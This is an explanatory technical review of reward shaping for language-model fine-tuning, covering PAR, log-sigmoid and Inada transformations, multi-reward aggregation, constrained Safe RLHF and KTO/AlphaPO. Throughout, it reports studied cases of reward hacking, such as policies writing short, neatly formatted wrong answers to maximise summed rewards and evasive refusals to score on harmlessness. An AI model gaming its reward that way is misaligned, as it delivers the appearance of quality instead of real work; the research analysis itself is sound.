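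The best evidence for the curve comes from a longer run, in which Fu and colleagues trained with PAR, min–max rescaling and WARM for two epochs instead of one. WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models (here five), had reached 60.7% on AlpacaEval after one epoch. PAR kept its high win rate through the second epoch, while the other two declined. One would expect this from the slopes. Min–max rescaling over a range of 20 points has a slope of 0.05 everywhere. PAR's slope is higher than that until an answer scores about 2.9 points above the reference, and lower beyond it, so PAR pushes harder early on and more gently once scores are high. A stronger KL penalty might also have kept min–max rescaling stable for longer.

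### Ceilings and shifted curves

Fu and colleagues also trained on raw scores with a ceiling. One version used min(r, 5), which equals the raw score up to 5 and stays at 5 for any higher score. Lower ceilings reduced reward hacking over two epochs of training.

Fu and colleagues' test is close to the control missing from Wang and colleagues' study, a reward that increases linearly up to some level and is flat above it. The ceiling was the same for every prompt, so it lacked a proper reference, but it still helped. The reward had no lower limit. The experiment therefore supports an upper limit on the reward, but not bounds at both ends or a smooth curve.

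The position of the ceiling is consistent with the score at which hacking began. Policies trained on raw, mean–standard-deviation, clipped and log-sigmoid rewards all began to show hacking when the reward model's score reached a threshold of around 6. With PAR and min–max rescaling, the scores never got that high. The simplest reading is that these rewards all moved policies towards the same threshold and differed mainly in how fast. The KL penalty had a similar effect in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

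To test the preference for a steep start, Fu and colleagues compared several S-shaped functions with and without centring. One was the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(s) = 2σ(2s) − 1, a sigmoid rescaled to have a steeper middle and a range from −1 to 1. Functions of centred scores had higher win rates than functions of raw scores. The researchers attribute this to the steep slope at the start of training. But centring also gives every prompt its own zero, which a curved reward needs in any case, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

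The shifted function σ(3(s − 3)) has the same bounds as PAR, but it is steepest 3 points above the reference, and its slope at the reference is only about 0.0004. A policy trained with it improved slowly at first and later hacked the reward. So a reward can be S-shaped, bounded and properly centred and still fail if it is steepest where the reward model is unreliable.

### Why the log-sigmoid did worse than in its first tests

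Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid beat raw scores at every KL divergence they examined. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, it also did far better than raw scores but finished slightly below the starting model on AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate. Its best checkpoint had a 72.2% win rate, the highest of any method, so the decline came later in training.

A weak penalty is one likely cause. Wang and colleagues used λ values of about 0.02 or more with the log-sigmoid, and Fu and colleagues used 0.005. With λ at 0.005, raising the chance of beating the reference from 90% to 99% multiplies an answer's weight by about 190 million in the exact solution, so the curve is flat there only compared with the linear reward. Fu and colleagues also tuned their settings to keep the reward model's score growing, which makes overoptimisation more likely for any reward that allows it.

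The position of the reference probably matters too. The log-sigmoid in this test used the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores as its reference, following Wang and colleagues, whereas PAR used ordinary answers from the starting policy. If scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 85th percentile is about 2.1 points above the average. For an answer 4 points above the average, in the region where hacking begins, the log-sigmoid then has a slope of 0.13, about seven times PAR's slope of 0.018 with an average answer as its reference. If both used the same reference, their slopes there would be almost identical. The failure of the shifted sigmoid suggests that this difference could be important.

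The log-sigmoid's lack of a lower limit may also have contributed. An answer 10 points below the reference earns about −10 under the log-sigmoid and nearly 0 under PAR, so the log-sigmoid exposes the critic to much larger swings in reward. The experiment changed both the curve and the reference, so we can't tell which change hurt the log-sigmoid. Running the log-sigmoid with PAR's references would be an easy way to find out.

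### Results without a critic

GRPO makes it easier to isolate the effect of curvature. It subtracts the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt and divides by the group's standard deviation, so any linear rescaling cancels out. Fu and colleagues prove this, and in their GRPO runs on Gemma2-2B, raw scores, min–max rescaling and mean–standard-deviation scaling gave similar results. Any systematic advantage for PAR under GRPO must therefore come from its curvature.

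With GRPO, PAR did slightly better than raw scores in the later stages of training. None of the GRPO policies hacked the reward, so there was little for a curve to prevent. Their win rates fell a little towards the end, but the reward model's scores fell too. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also undo some of the flattening.

Fu and colleagues think GRPO avoided hacking because it has no critic to destabilise. That may be true in their setting, but an unstable critic cannot be the only cause of overoptimisation. Ono and colleagues saw quality collapse with Dr.GRPO, which also lacks a critic, and Gao and colleagues saw a decline with best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the policy at all. An unstable critic may still make PPO fail faster and more dramatically, as in the 0.1% result.

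Zhang and Ranganath's PPO comparison is the closest thing to an independent test of PAR's reward. It found no significant advantage for the preference probability over the log-odds. The comparison averaged over several values of λ, while Fu and colleagues' main test used one. Zhang and Ranganath's averages show nothing like the gap between 70.8% and 0.1%, which suggests that much of that gap came from running raw scores with a very weak penalty and no early stopping.

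## Combining helpfulness and harmlessness with concave rewards

Developers usually want a model to be good in several ways, and they often fit a separate reward model for each quality. Training needs a single number, so they combine the scores, most commonly by adding them. If they apply a curve to each score before adding, the top-ranked answer can change, which never happens with a single reward.

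### How one score pays for another

When raw scores are simply added, a point of helpfulness makes up for a missing point of harmlessness, however low the harmlessness score is. Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt from someone in a county jail who asks about common methods of escape. One answer recommends destroying the building and the "awful people" in it. Another mentions broken windows and adds that this could cause harm. The first answer has a dangerously low harmlessness score, but it scores higher on helpfulness, so the two totals are equal.

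In an example from Wang and colleagues, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference answer on each of two qualities, while another has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. Adding raw scores is equivalent to multiplying odds, which gives 81 for both answers. If the two answers start out equally likely, training on the plain sum keeps them equally likely at any λ. The table adds a more extreme case with the same total.

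| Chance of beating the reference on each quality | Weight at λ = 1: sum of raw scores | Weight at λ = 1: sum of log-sigmoid rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 81 | 0.81 |
| 45% and 99% | 81 | 0.45 |
| 10% and 99.86% | 81 | 0.10 |

Changing the weights in the sum does not solve the problem, because no fixed pair of weights ranks the balanced answer above both the 45%/99% answer and a 99%/45% one. Putting more weight on the first quality moves the balanced answer ahead of the 45%/99% one, but it also moves the 99%/45% answer ahead of the balanced one.

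### Good on every count

Wang and colleagues want the policy to write answers that are good on every quality, where "good" again means better than a reference answer. The utility is then the logarithm of the probability that an answer passes on all counts. If the judgements on different qualities are independent, that probability is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

u(x, y) = log σ(s₁) + log σ(s₂) + … + log σ(sₙ),

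where each s is the centred score on one quality. In the example, the balanced answer's chance of passing on both counts is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the lopsided answer's is 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45. At λ = 1, training favours the balanced answer by about 1.8 to 1. At λ = 0.1, the ratio would be about 395 to 1.

The change comes from the slopes of the log-sigmoid. For the lopsided answer, the slope is 0.55 on the weak quality and 0.01 on the strong one, so a small increase in the weak quality raises the reward about 55 times as much as the same increase in the strong one.

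This protection depends on one of the scores being above its reference. Below the reference the log-sigmoid is almost linear, so a higher score on one quality can still offset a lower score on the other. An answer 4 points below on both qualities gets only 1.1 times the weight of one that is 6 points below on one quality and 2 points below on the other.

### Are the judgements independent?

The reward models separately estimate how likely an answer is to pass on each quality, but those two probabilities alone don't determine the chance of passing on both. Wang and colleagues therefore assume independence for a given prompt and answer, meaning that knowing the answer passed on helpfulness doesn't change the probability that it passes on harmlessness. Across different answers, helpful ones may still be more or less likely to be harmless than unhelpful ones.

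Their example still works without this assumption. If two events have probabilities p and q, the chance of both lies between p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q. This range is 0.80 to 0.90 for the balanced answer and 0.44 to 0.45 for the lopsided one, so the chance of both is higher for the balanced answer however the judgements are related.

The assumption matters more when judges are divided. Suppose someone asks about combining two medicines, and a detailed answer has a 60% chance of being judged helpful and a 60% chance of being judged harmless. If the judges who find the detail useful tend to be the ones who find it dangerous, as few as 20% may approve of the answer on both counts. A vaguer answer might win approval on both counts from the same half of the judges. The sum of log-sigmoid rewards corresponds to estimates of 36% joint approval for the detailed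 answer and 25% for the vaguer one, so it wrongly ranks the detailed answer higher.

Overlapping qualities cause a different error. If one reward model scores accuracy and another scores helpfulness, judges may nearly always give the same verdict on both. If the chance of passing each is p, the true chance of passing both is then close to p, but the formula gives p². The formula therefore counts the shared quality twice, which has the same effect on that quality as halving λ.

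Wang and colleagues do not test the assumption, and they could not do so with Anthropic's data, because each comparison has a label for only one quality. A test would need several people to judge the same answers on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### The best-of-k and PPO results

Wang and colleagues compared the plain sum of the rewards with the sum of the log-sigmoid rewards, using the models and data from their single-reward experiments. They used best-of-k sampling, with up to 191 answers per prompt, and PPO at a range of penalty strengths, with prompts only from the helpfulness data. For the plain sum, they tried nine weightings and reported the best, which put 50% of the weight on helpfulness for best-of-k and 60% for PPO. The log-sigmoid rewards had equal weights, and their reference values controlled the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. A lower reference value for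 one quality makes its reward flatten sooner, so training concentrates on the other.

An answer counted as a win if the larger T5-XXL reward models scored it above the starting policy's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Summing log-sigmoid rewards produced more wins with both procedures, though Wang and colleagues again plot the win rates without giving a table.

The best-of-k result is especially useful for judging the effect of the curve. Multiplying the combined reward by a constant does not change which of the k answers ranks first, so the strength of training cannot explain the difference. PPO's failure to reach its optimum cannot explain it either, because best-of-k does not use PPO. With PPO, the log-sigmoid sum already did better than the plain sum at low KL divergence, where there had been little chance for reward hacking. At high divergence, the plain sum did worse and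 the gap became much larger.

The choice of measure favours the log-sigmoid sum, though, because a win requires passing two thresholds, which is almost exactly what that sum is designed to encourage. A very helpful answer with slightly below-median harmlessness counts as a failure, even if a user might think its helpfulness makes up for that. The experiment shows that the log-sigmoid sum achieves this goal better than a plain sum does, but it doesn't test whether users share the goal.

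Wang and colleagues also found that the plain sum made reward hacking worse. The sum pushed the policy towards very high harmlessness scores, even though harmlessness had the smaller weight. The policy kept its helpfulness scores up by exploiting the helpfulness reward model more than it did when trained on helpfulness alone.

### The Inada transformation

Maura-Rivero and colleagues start from economics instead of probability. Economists often assume that a utility function, which measures a person's satisfaction from some quantity of a good, meets the Inada conditions. For someone who eats bread, these are:

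- More bread always adds some utility.
- Each further piece adds less than the one before.
- As the amount of bread grows without limit, the value of another piece falls to zero.
- As the amount shrinks to nothing, the value of another piece grows without limit.

A standard function with these properties has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

U(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or log C when γ = 1.

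Here C is the quantity consumed and γ sets the curvature. At γ = 0 the function is linear. The slope is C^(−γ), so at γ = 1 doubling the quantity adds the same utility whatever the starting amount. "Constant relative" means that a person's attitude to a gamble over a given percentage of their wealth does not depend on how wealthy they are.

Raw scores can be negative, where log C has no value, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the CRRA function only above a threshold τ and a straight line below it. Their Inada Reward Transformation turns a raw score r into

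U(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ, and β(r − τ) if r is at or below τ.

The penalty factor β sets the slope of the straight part. With the chosen values of β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0, the slope is 2 for scores below zero. Above zero it is 1/(1 + r), which starts at 1 and falls as the score r rises.

The function only partly meets the conditions it is named after. Its slope below the threshold is finite and constant, so an extra point raises the reward by the same amount for a terrible answer as for a mediocre one. This violates the second and fourth conditions in the region where the researchers most want the reward to respond to bad answers. The log-sigmoid is also nearly straight at low scores, so the two methods are similar in this respect.

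They differ more at high scores, because the logarithm flattens slowly and has no upper limit. At λ = 0.2, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues used, raising an answer's score from the threshold to 4 points above it multiplies the answer's weight by about 3,100 under the logarithm. The same rise would multiply the weight by 485 million under the linear reward and by 29 under a log-sigmoid with its reference at the threshold.

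A more basic problem is that a reward model's zero is arbitrary for each prompt, whereas zero bread means no bread. A fixed threshold of zero may therefore double the harmlessness reward for every answer to one prompt and flatten it for every answer to another, even if the answers to both prompts are equally harmful. Relative risk aversion also loses its meaning, because the size of a 10% increase in a score depends on where zero lies.

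### The Gemma 2B test

Maura-Rivero and colleagues used Gemma 2B, a small Google model, as both the policy and the two reward models. They fitted the reward models to half of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained the policy on prompts from the helpfulness data with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. In the main test, they transformed only the harmlessness score and added it to the raw helpfulness score. The baseline was the unweighted sum of the two raw scores.

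A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, compared the two policies' answers and could declare a tie. On harmlessness, the policy trained with the transformed reward won about 34% of comparisons, lost about 11%, and tied in 55%. Its win rate was 0.75 excluding ties, and its preference rate, which counts each tie as half a win, was 0.61. On helpfulness, the win rate and preference rate were both 0.52.

The baseline policy was weak. Its response to a request for hot dog toppings suggested none, but included a smiley face and a statement that it was an AI language model and not a doctor. The policy trained on the transformed reward recommended onions and garlic powder. The baseline had clearly learned to exploit both reward models, and a stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop might have prevented much of this. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used one penalty strength for both policies and did not compare them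 at equal KL divergence. They also did not try a plain sum with more weight on harmlessness, which could have produced some of the same gain.

### What the ablation says about curvature

The most useful result on diminishing returns is the ablation, in which Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed one part of the transformation at a time. All figures below compare a policy with the plain-sum baseline.

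| Transformation of the harmlessness score | Harmlessness: preference rate | Harmlessness: win rate without ties | Helpfulness: preference rate | Helpfulness: win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (β = 2, γ = 1) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| No curvature above the threshold (β = 2, γ = 0) | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| No extra penalty below it (β = 1, γ = 1) | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

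Removing the curvature slightly lowered harmlessness and slightly raised helpfulness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose their settings by the average win rate without ties, which puts the full version marginally ahead. By the average preference rate, the version without curvature was better (0.58 against 0.565), and it had the highest average of all 24 settings on the test prompts. That version consists of two straight lines that meet at the threshold. It is still concave in the loose sense that its slope never rises, but it does not flatten gradually as answers improve.

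Removing the extra penalty was far more damaging, because the policy became evasive and its helpfulness collapsed. The researchers conclude that the penalty on very harmful answers accounts for most of the benefit. But the result conflicts with theory. Without the penalty, the harmlessness reward is nowhere steeper than in the baseline, and above the threshold it is flatter, so the best policy should give up some harmlessness for more helpfulness.

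The full set of results suggests that the training runs varied a lot. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the transformation only subtracts τ from every score, which cannot change the best policy. Yet thresholds of −10, −1 and 5 gave helpfulness preference rates of 0.51, 0.63 and 0.52. This spread of 0.12 is larger than the 0.07 effect of removing the curvature. The reported standard errors of about 0.01 are roughly what 2,000 judged prompts would give, so they probably do not include differences between training runs.

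The collapse in helpfulness is too large to dismiss in the same way, but it did not appear at every threshold. With the same curvature and no extra penalty, a threshold of 5 gave a helpfulness preference rate of 0.57. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for both the penalty and the curve. Maura-Rivero and colleagues presented the work again at a 2026 workshop with the same numbers, and they list the choice of threshold and the small size of the models as open problems.

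### Rewards that a curve cannot fix

Two papers from 2026 find the same kind of compensation in training on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) summed rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Over five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, as the policy learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers. Each reward measured something worthwhile, so the failure came from summing them.

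Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-Reward Hacking* why this happens even when a policy starts out trying to solve the problems. In their theoretical model, one kind of answer always earns an easy reward, such as one for brevity, while another kind earns a hard reward, for correctness, only some of the time. If both rewards count equally, the first kind of answer earns more on average. They prove that an idealised form of GRPO without a KL penalty then converges to the easy behaviour from any starting point. The result holds for any symmetric combination of the rewards that gives more for one success than for none.

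A sum of log-sigmoid rewards with equal references meets that description. Applying a curve to a reward that is always 0 or 1 only shifts and rescales it, because a straight line passes through any two points. With equal references, the transformed sum is therefore the plain sum, shifted and rescaled, and GRPO cancels both changes. Different references for the two rewards would only change their weights. Li and colleagues found that lowering the weight on the easy reward delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and that a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

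Their own method makes the easy reward conditional on the hard one, so a short answer earns credit for brevity only if it is correct. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the policy solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% when the two rewards were simply added, and its answers were 44% shorter than those of a policy trained on correctness alone. Meta used a similar condition for Llama 2, ignoring the helpfulness score when the safety score was very low. Chat models have the same problem with refusals, which are an easy and reliable way to score well on harmlessness.

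Yuan and colleagues instead change the weights during training. Their method lowers the weight of a quality when its average is high and stable, and raises it when the quality is lagging, erratic or no longer improving. This is a kind of diminishing return that depends on the policy's average performance rather than the score of each answer. Another 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 55.9% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks before training, 37.5% after training on the fixed sum and 60.7% after training with changing weights. But its format compliance was lower with changing weights, at 70.2% compared with 94.4% under the fixed sum.

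### Limits on harm and aversion to risk

A developer can also set a limit on harm instead of choosing a fixed weighting of helpfulness against harmlessness. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, fits a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a chosen limit. It trains the policy on the reward minus a multiple of the cost, raising the multiple while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it once the policy is within the limit. At any moment, the combined reward is still linear in both scores.

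Many very safe answers can offset a few very harmful ones when only the average cost is limited. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) therefore constrain the whole distribution of costs. They sort the policy's costs from lowest to highest, do the same for the starting policy, and compare the two lists position by position. The improvements must add up to a required total, and developers can give more weight to the positions with the highest costs. The constraint ignores positions where the policy has become worse, so it guarantees lower risk only if there are no such positions.

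Chittepu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, three times for each method. The cost model used in training rated 55% of the starting policy's answers as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 88% to 97% for the seven versions of the new method. The version that reached 97% put all its weight on the worst answers, but it scored lower on helpfulness than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini judged this version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. That difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

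*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related objective, which maximises the average reward over only the worst fraction of answers. Like a concave reward, this focuses training on improving bad answers. But the cut-off moves with the policy, so training always focuses on whichever answers are currently the worst, and developers don't have to decide when an answer is good enough. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model is writing.

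These methods can still fail if the scores are wrong. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a correction for a developer who can estimate how uncertain each score is. If the possible scores of an answer follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cautious reward is

μ − σ²/(2λ).

Suppose two answers both have an estimated score of 2 and λ is 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for one and 1.5 for the other, their rewards are 1.75 and −0.25. A saturating curve would give both the same reward because it depends only on the score. The correction lowers a high score only when the score is uncertain, and it grows as the KL penalty weakens, which is when errors do the most damage. It requires a reliable estimate of the standard deviation, which a reward model that outputs one number does not provide.

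## Reward shapes in training without a separate reward model: KTO and AlphaPO

DPO and related methods train the policy directly on recorded judgements, so they have no raw score to put through a curve. Researchers have tried curves in these methods too, but applied them to the policy's own probabilities. The results are therefore easy to misread as evidence about how much people value better answers.

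### The reward implied by a policy

The formula for the best policy also works backwards. If π′ is the best policy for a utility u, then

u(x, y) = λ log(π′(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + λ log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. DPO therefore uses λ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) as the answer's score, called the implied reward. Training adjusts the policy until the differences between implied rewards predict people's choices.

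Suppose λ is 0.1, and training has made one answer ten times as likely as before and another half as likely. Their implied rewards are 0.23 and −0.07, so the policy in effect predicts that 57% of people prefer the first answer. If the share in the data is higher, training pushes the two probabilities further apart.

Raheja and Pochhi point out that an implied reward is poorly calibrated for answers the starting policy rarely writes, and that DPO satisfies the KL constraint only at its optimum, not during training.

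Methods that train without a separate reward model can include a curve in two places. KTO puts one in the loss, which determines how strongly each example affects the policy. AlphaPO changes the formula that turns a probability into an implied reward.

### KTO: gains and losses around a reference point

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, become less sensitive to further changes as the outcome moves away from that point, and feel losses more strongly than gains. From experiments with monetary gambles, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that the median person values a gain of z dollars at z^0.88 and a loss of the same size at −2.25 · z^0.88.

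That curve is only slightly bent. Doubling a gain multiplies its value by 1.84, and the value has no upper limit. Ethayarajh and colleagues found the power function numerically unstable in training, so they replaced it with the sigmoid. The sigmoid also has diminishing sensitivity in both directions, but it saturates.

KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, needs only a label for each answer, desirable or undesirable. Write r for log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). The value of an answer is

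w_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) if it is desirable, and

w_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable,

and training maximises the average value. The weights w_D and w_U are both 1 by default, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. In practice β has much the same effect as λ in DPO.

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the starting policy, which is the average of r over the policy's own answers. A desirable answer counts as a gain if training has raised its probability by more than that average. Computing z₀ exactly would be slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with an answer to a different prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and uses zero if the result is negative. This reference point measures a change in probability, while the reference answers that Wang and colleagues use set a standard of quality.

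The default version of KTO retains little of prospect theory. It weights desirable and undesirable examples equally, which removes the greater sensitivity to losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that most benchmark results were better when desirable examples had between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They also acknowledge that people almost certainly don't judge text according to a value function for monetary gambles.

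### Replacing the S-shaped curve

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a model derived from Mistral 7B, for one pass through UltraFeedback to test the curve. They split each preference pair into a desirable and an undesirable example. One version of KTO kept the sigmoid, one used the concave function log σ, and one used a linear function.

| Benchmark | S-shaped (KTO) | Concave | Linear | DPO | Before training |
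|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.6 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 58.2 | 57.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 53.5 | 42.5 | 42.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.9 | 30.6 | 28.8 | 30.1 | 30.1 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 52.6 | 43.2 | 6.1 | 44.1 | 46.3 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 31.2 | 36.6 | 33.6 | 36.5 | 36.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate on open requests) | 12.5 | 7.4 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
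| Average | 39.9 | 36.4 | 29.7 | 36.1 | 35.9 |

The S-shaped curve did best on five of the six benchmarks and worst on TydiQA. Its lead over the concave curve comes from GSM8K, BBH and AlpacaEval 2, since the gaps on MMLU and HumanEval are only 0.3 points. The linear version's poor average is mostly due to its very low score on BBH. Without BBH, it averages 34.4, close to the concave version's 35.1, and it beat the concave version on AlpacaEval 2.

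The concave version also scored within 2.5 points of DPO on every benchmark. DPO's loss contains the same log σ, so the shape of the curve may explain most of KTO's lead over DPO in this experiment.

Each curve has only one result, and KTO's scores are sensitive to its settings. Halving w_D lowered the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5, a bigger drop than switching to the concave curve caused. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the GSM8K score to 45.0. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the learning rate matters more than any other setting, and that KTO's best rate is usually two to ten times DPO's. By default they ran every method at DPO's rate, which should have suited the concave version at least as well as KTO itself. The linear version might have done better at a lower rate.

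### Which examples the curve ignores

In KTO, the slope of the curve at an example determines how strongly that example changes the policy. The table gives this strength for a desirable answer at β = 0.1, leaving out a constant factor. The columns show how far r is above or below the reference point, in nats.

| Curve | −50 | −20 | 0 | +20 | +50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped | 0.007 | 0.105 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.007 |
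| Concave | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.007 |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A shortfall of 50 nats is not extreme for a whole answer. If the answer has 200 tokens (words or parts of words), each token has become about 22% less likely on average.

Above the reference point, the S-shaped and concave curves soon have almost the same effect, and with either one the policy stops learning from desirable answers that it has already made much more likely. With the concave curve, the policy learns most from the examples it gets badly wrong, but with the S-shaped curve it learns almost nothing from them.

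Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, because an answer that is labeled desirable but is hard for the policy to learn may be mislabeled. KTO may also ignore examples that are hard but correct. To limit this, they suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) makes a similar comparison for small classifiers, where KTO amounts to logistic regression with less weight on confident examples.

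Wrong labels were probably common in this experiment. Ethayarajh and colleagues split the preference pairs using what they call a naive conversion, which labelled an excellent answer "undesirable" if it lost to a slightly better one and a poor answer "desirable" if it beat a worse one. A curve that gives almost no weight to hard-to-fit examples has an obvious advantage on such data, regardless of how people value the difference between a good answer and an excellent one.

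The ablation therefore provides little evidence about diminishing returns. The comparison between the S-shaped and concave curves mainly tests how to treat examples the policy gets wrong. The linear version removes the flattening at the top, but it also removes any point at which training should stop. A policy can always improve a linear loss by making undesirable answers even less likely, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. That may explain the collapse on BBH.

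DPO shows that a curve in the loss is different from a curve in the utility function. It applies the concave function log σ to the gap between implied rewards, but its optimal policy is the one for a linear reward. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO and PPO both belong to a family of "human-aware losses", which apply a curve to gains and losses around a reference point. *Humanline* (2025) extends this view to GRPO and describes all of these methods as differing only in the curve and in how they set the reference point. A method can belong to this family whether or not its underlying reward saturates.

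KTO's curve also doesn't keep the policy moderate when people disagree. Suppose 60% of judges prefer answer A to answer B, but the starting policy writes B 70% of the time. At λ = 1, DPO's best policy writes A 39% of the time, so B remains more common even though only a minority prefers it. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO, with equal weights, always moves the policy towards A. The push weakens as the curve flattens but never changes direction, so with enough training the policy would almost always write A, however small the majority.

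### KTO after its first tests

Other results from Ethayarajh and colleagues bear on how much a finely graded reward matters. They trained models with a simplified, offline form of PPO that gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected answer −1. This method matched DPO on every model they tried except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters, but the method was unstable and hard to tune.

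The KTO paper also compared KTO with DPO using human judges. Workers at an annotation company chose between a trained model's answer and one from the OpenAssistant dataset, in 214 comparisons for each method. KTO won 72.9% of its comparisons and DPO 62.1%, a significant difference. When GPT-4 judged the same two models, the win rates were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant. KTO and DPO differ in their data format and reference point as well as in their curve, so these results compare the methods as a whole.

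Later researchers have been more reserved about KTO. *ConfPO* (2025) lists it among several variants that have shown no consistent advantage over DPO, based on a reading of earlier studies rather than a new experiment. KTO remains in use, partly because thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels are cheaper to collect than comparisons. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* is part of a widely used software library. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO's value function and reference point to train models that write code, and keeps both unchanged when judging a whole program.

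### AlphaPO: a family of curves in probability

AlphaPO modifies SimPO, a direct method that does without a starting policy. SimPO's implied reward is

(β/|y|) · log π(y|x),

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and β scales the reward. Dividing by length stops the total from favouring short answers, whose probabilities are naturally higher. SimPO also requires the preferred answer's reward to exceed the other's by a margin γ. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) points out that this reward ranks answers by the same likelihood the model uses when it writes, whereas DPO's implied reward often ranks them differently.

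Write q for π(y|x)^(1/|y|), which is the answer's average probability per token. An answer of 100 tokens with a total probability of 10^(−30), for example, has a q of about 0.5. SimPO's reward is then β log q. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, replace it with

β(1 − q^(−α))/α,

where α sets the shape.

| Setting | Shape | Reward at β = 1 | Slope at q = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
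| α = −1 | Linear | q − 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| α → 0 | Logarithmic (SimPO) | log q | 5, 2, 1.25 |
| α = 0.25 | Slightly more curved | 4(1 − q^(−0.25)) | 7.5, 2.4, 1.3 |
| α = 1 | Inverse-linear | 1 − 1/q | 25, 4, 1.6 |

The formula is the CRRA function that Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied to harmlessness scores, with q in place of consumption and a curvature of 1 + α. Gupta and colleagues took the formula from f-DPO, an earlier method that varies DPO's measure of divergence from the starting policy. f-DPO does not normalise by length, and in the original experiments no value of α did better than the one that gives ordinary DPO.

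### Why preferred answers become less likely

The losses in DPO and SimPO depend only on the gap between the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. As Wills and colleagues noted of DPO, training can widen that gap while making both answers less likely. This effect, called likelihood displacement, is common in practice. The lost probability goes to other answers, which is harmless if they are as good as the preferred one but can make the model much worse if they are bad.

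Because the reward depends on the logarithm of probability, the same difference in probability between two answers produces a larger reward gap when both are unlikely. Raising a probability from 0.1 to 0.15 adds about 0.4 to its logarithm, while raising one from 0.6 to 0.65 adds only 0.08.

When the preferred and rejected answers share much of their wording, making the rejected one less likely also makes the preferred one less likely. Gupta and colleagues show that the preferred answer becomes more likely only if the reward's slope at that answer is large enough relative to its slope at the rejected one. A larger α helps to meet this condition while the policy still favours the rejected answer, but a smaller α helps once it favours the preferred one, so no single α is best throughout training.

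The value of α also changes which pairs the policy learns from. Gupta and colleagues calculate the size of the gradient (how strongly a pair changes the policy) for an example pair of answers with log-probabilities of −1 and −2.

| α | Policy already favours the preferred answer | Policy favours the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1.26 | 3.41 |
| 0.25 | 1.63 | 7.05 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 46.8 |
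| 2 | 0.00000002 | 383 |

The policy learns little from any pair when α is very negative, and almost entirely from pairs it ranks in the wrong order when α is large and positive. KTO's S-shaped curve instead ignores the examples that the policy gets most wrong. Both methods succeeded despite treating hard examples differently, possibly because their data differed. For AlphaPO, Gupta and colleagues had a reward model rank five answers to each prompt and paired the best with the worst, which should produce fewer doubtful labels than splitting up ordinary comparisons.

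In training runs on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B with α between −2 and 2, displacement was largest near α = 0 and smaller towards both extremes. The best win rates came from values just above zero, so less displacement did not always mean better results. Gupta and colleagues argue that some displacement helps a model to generalise and produce varied answers, and that the aim is to control it.

### The AlpacaEval gains and the tuning behind them

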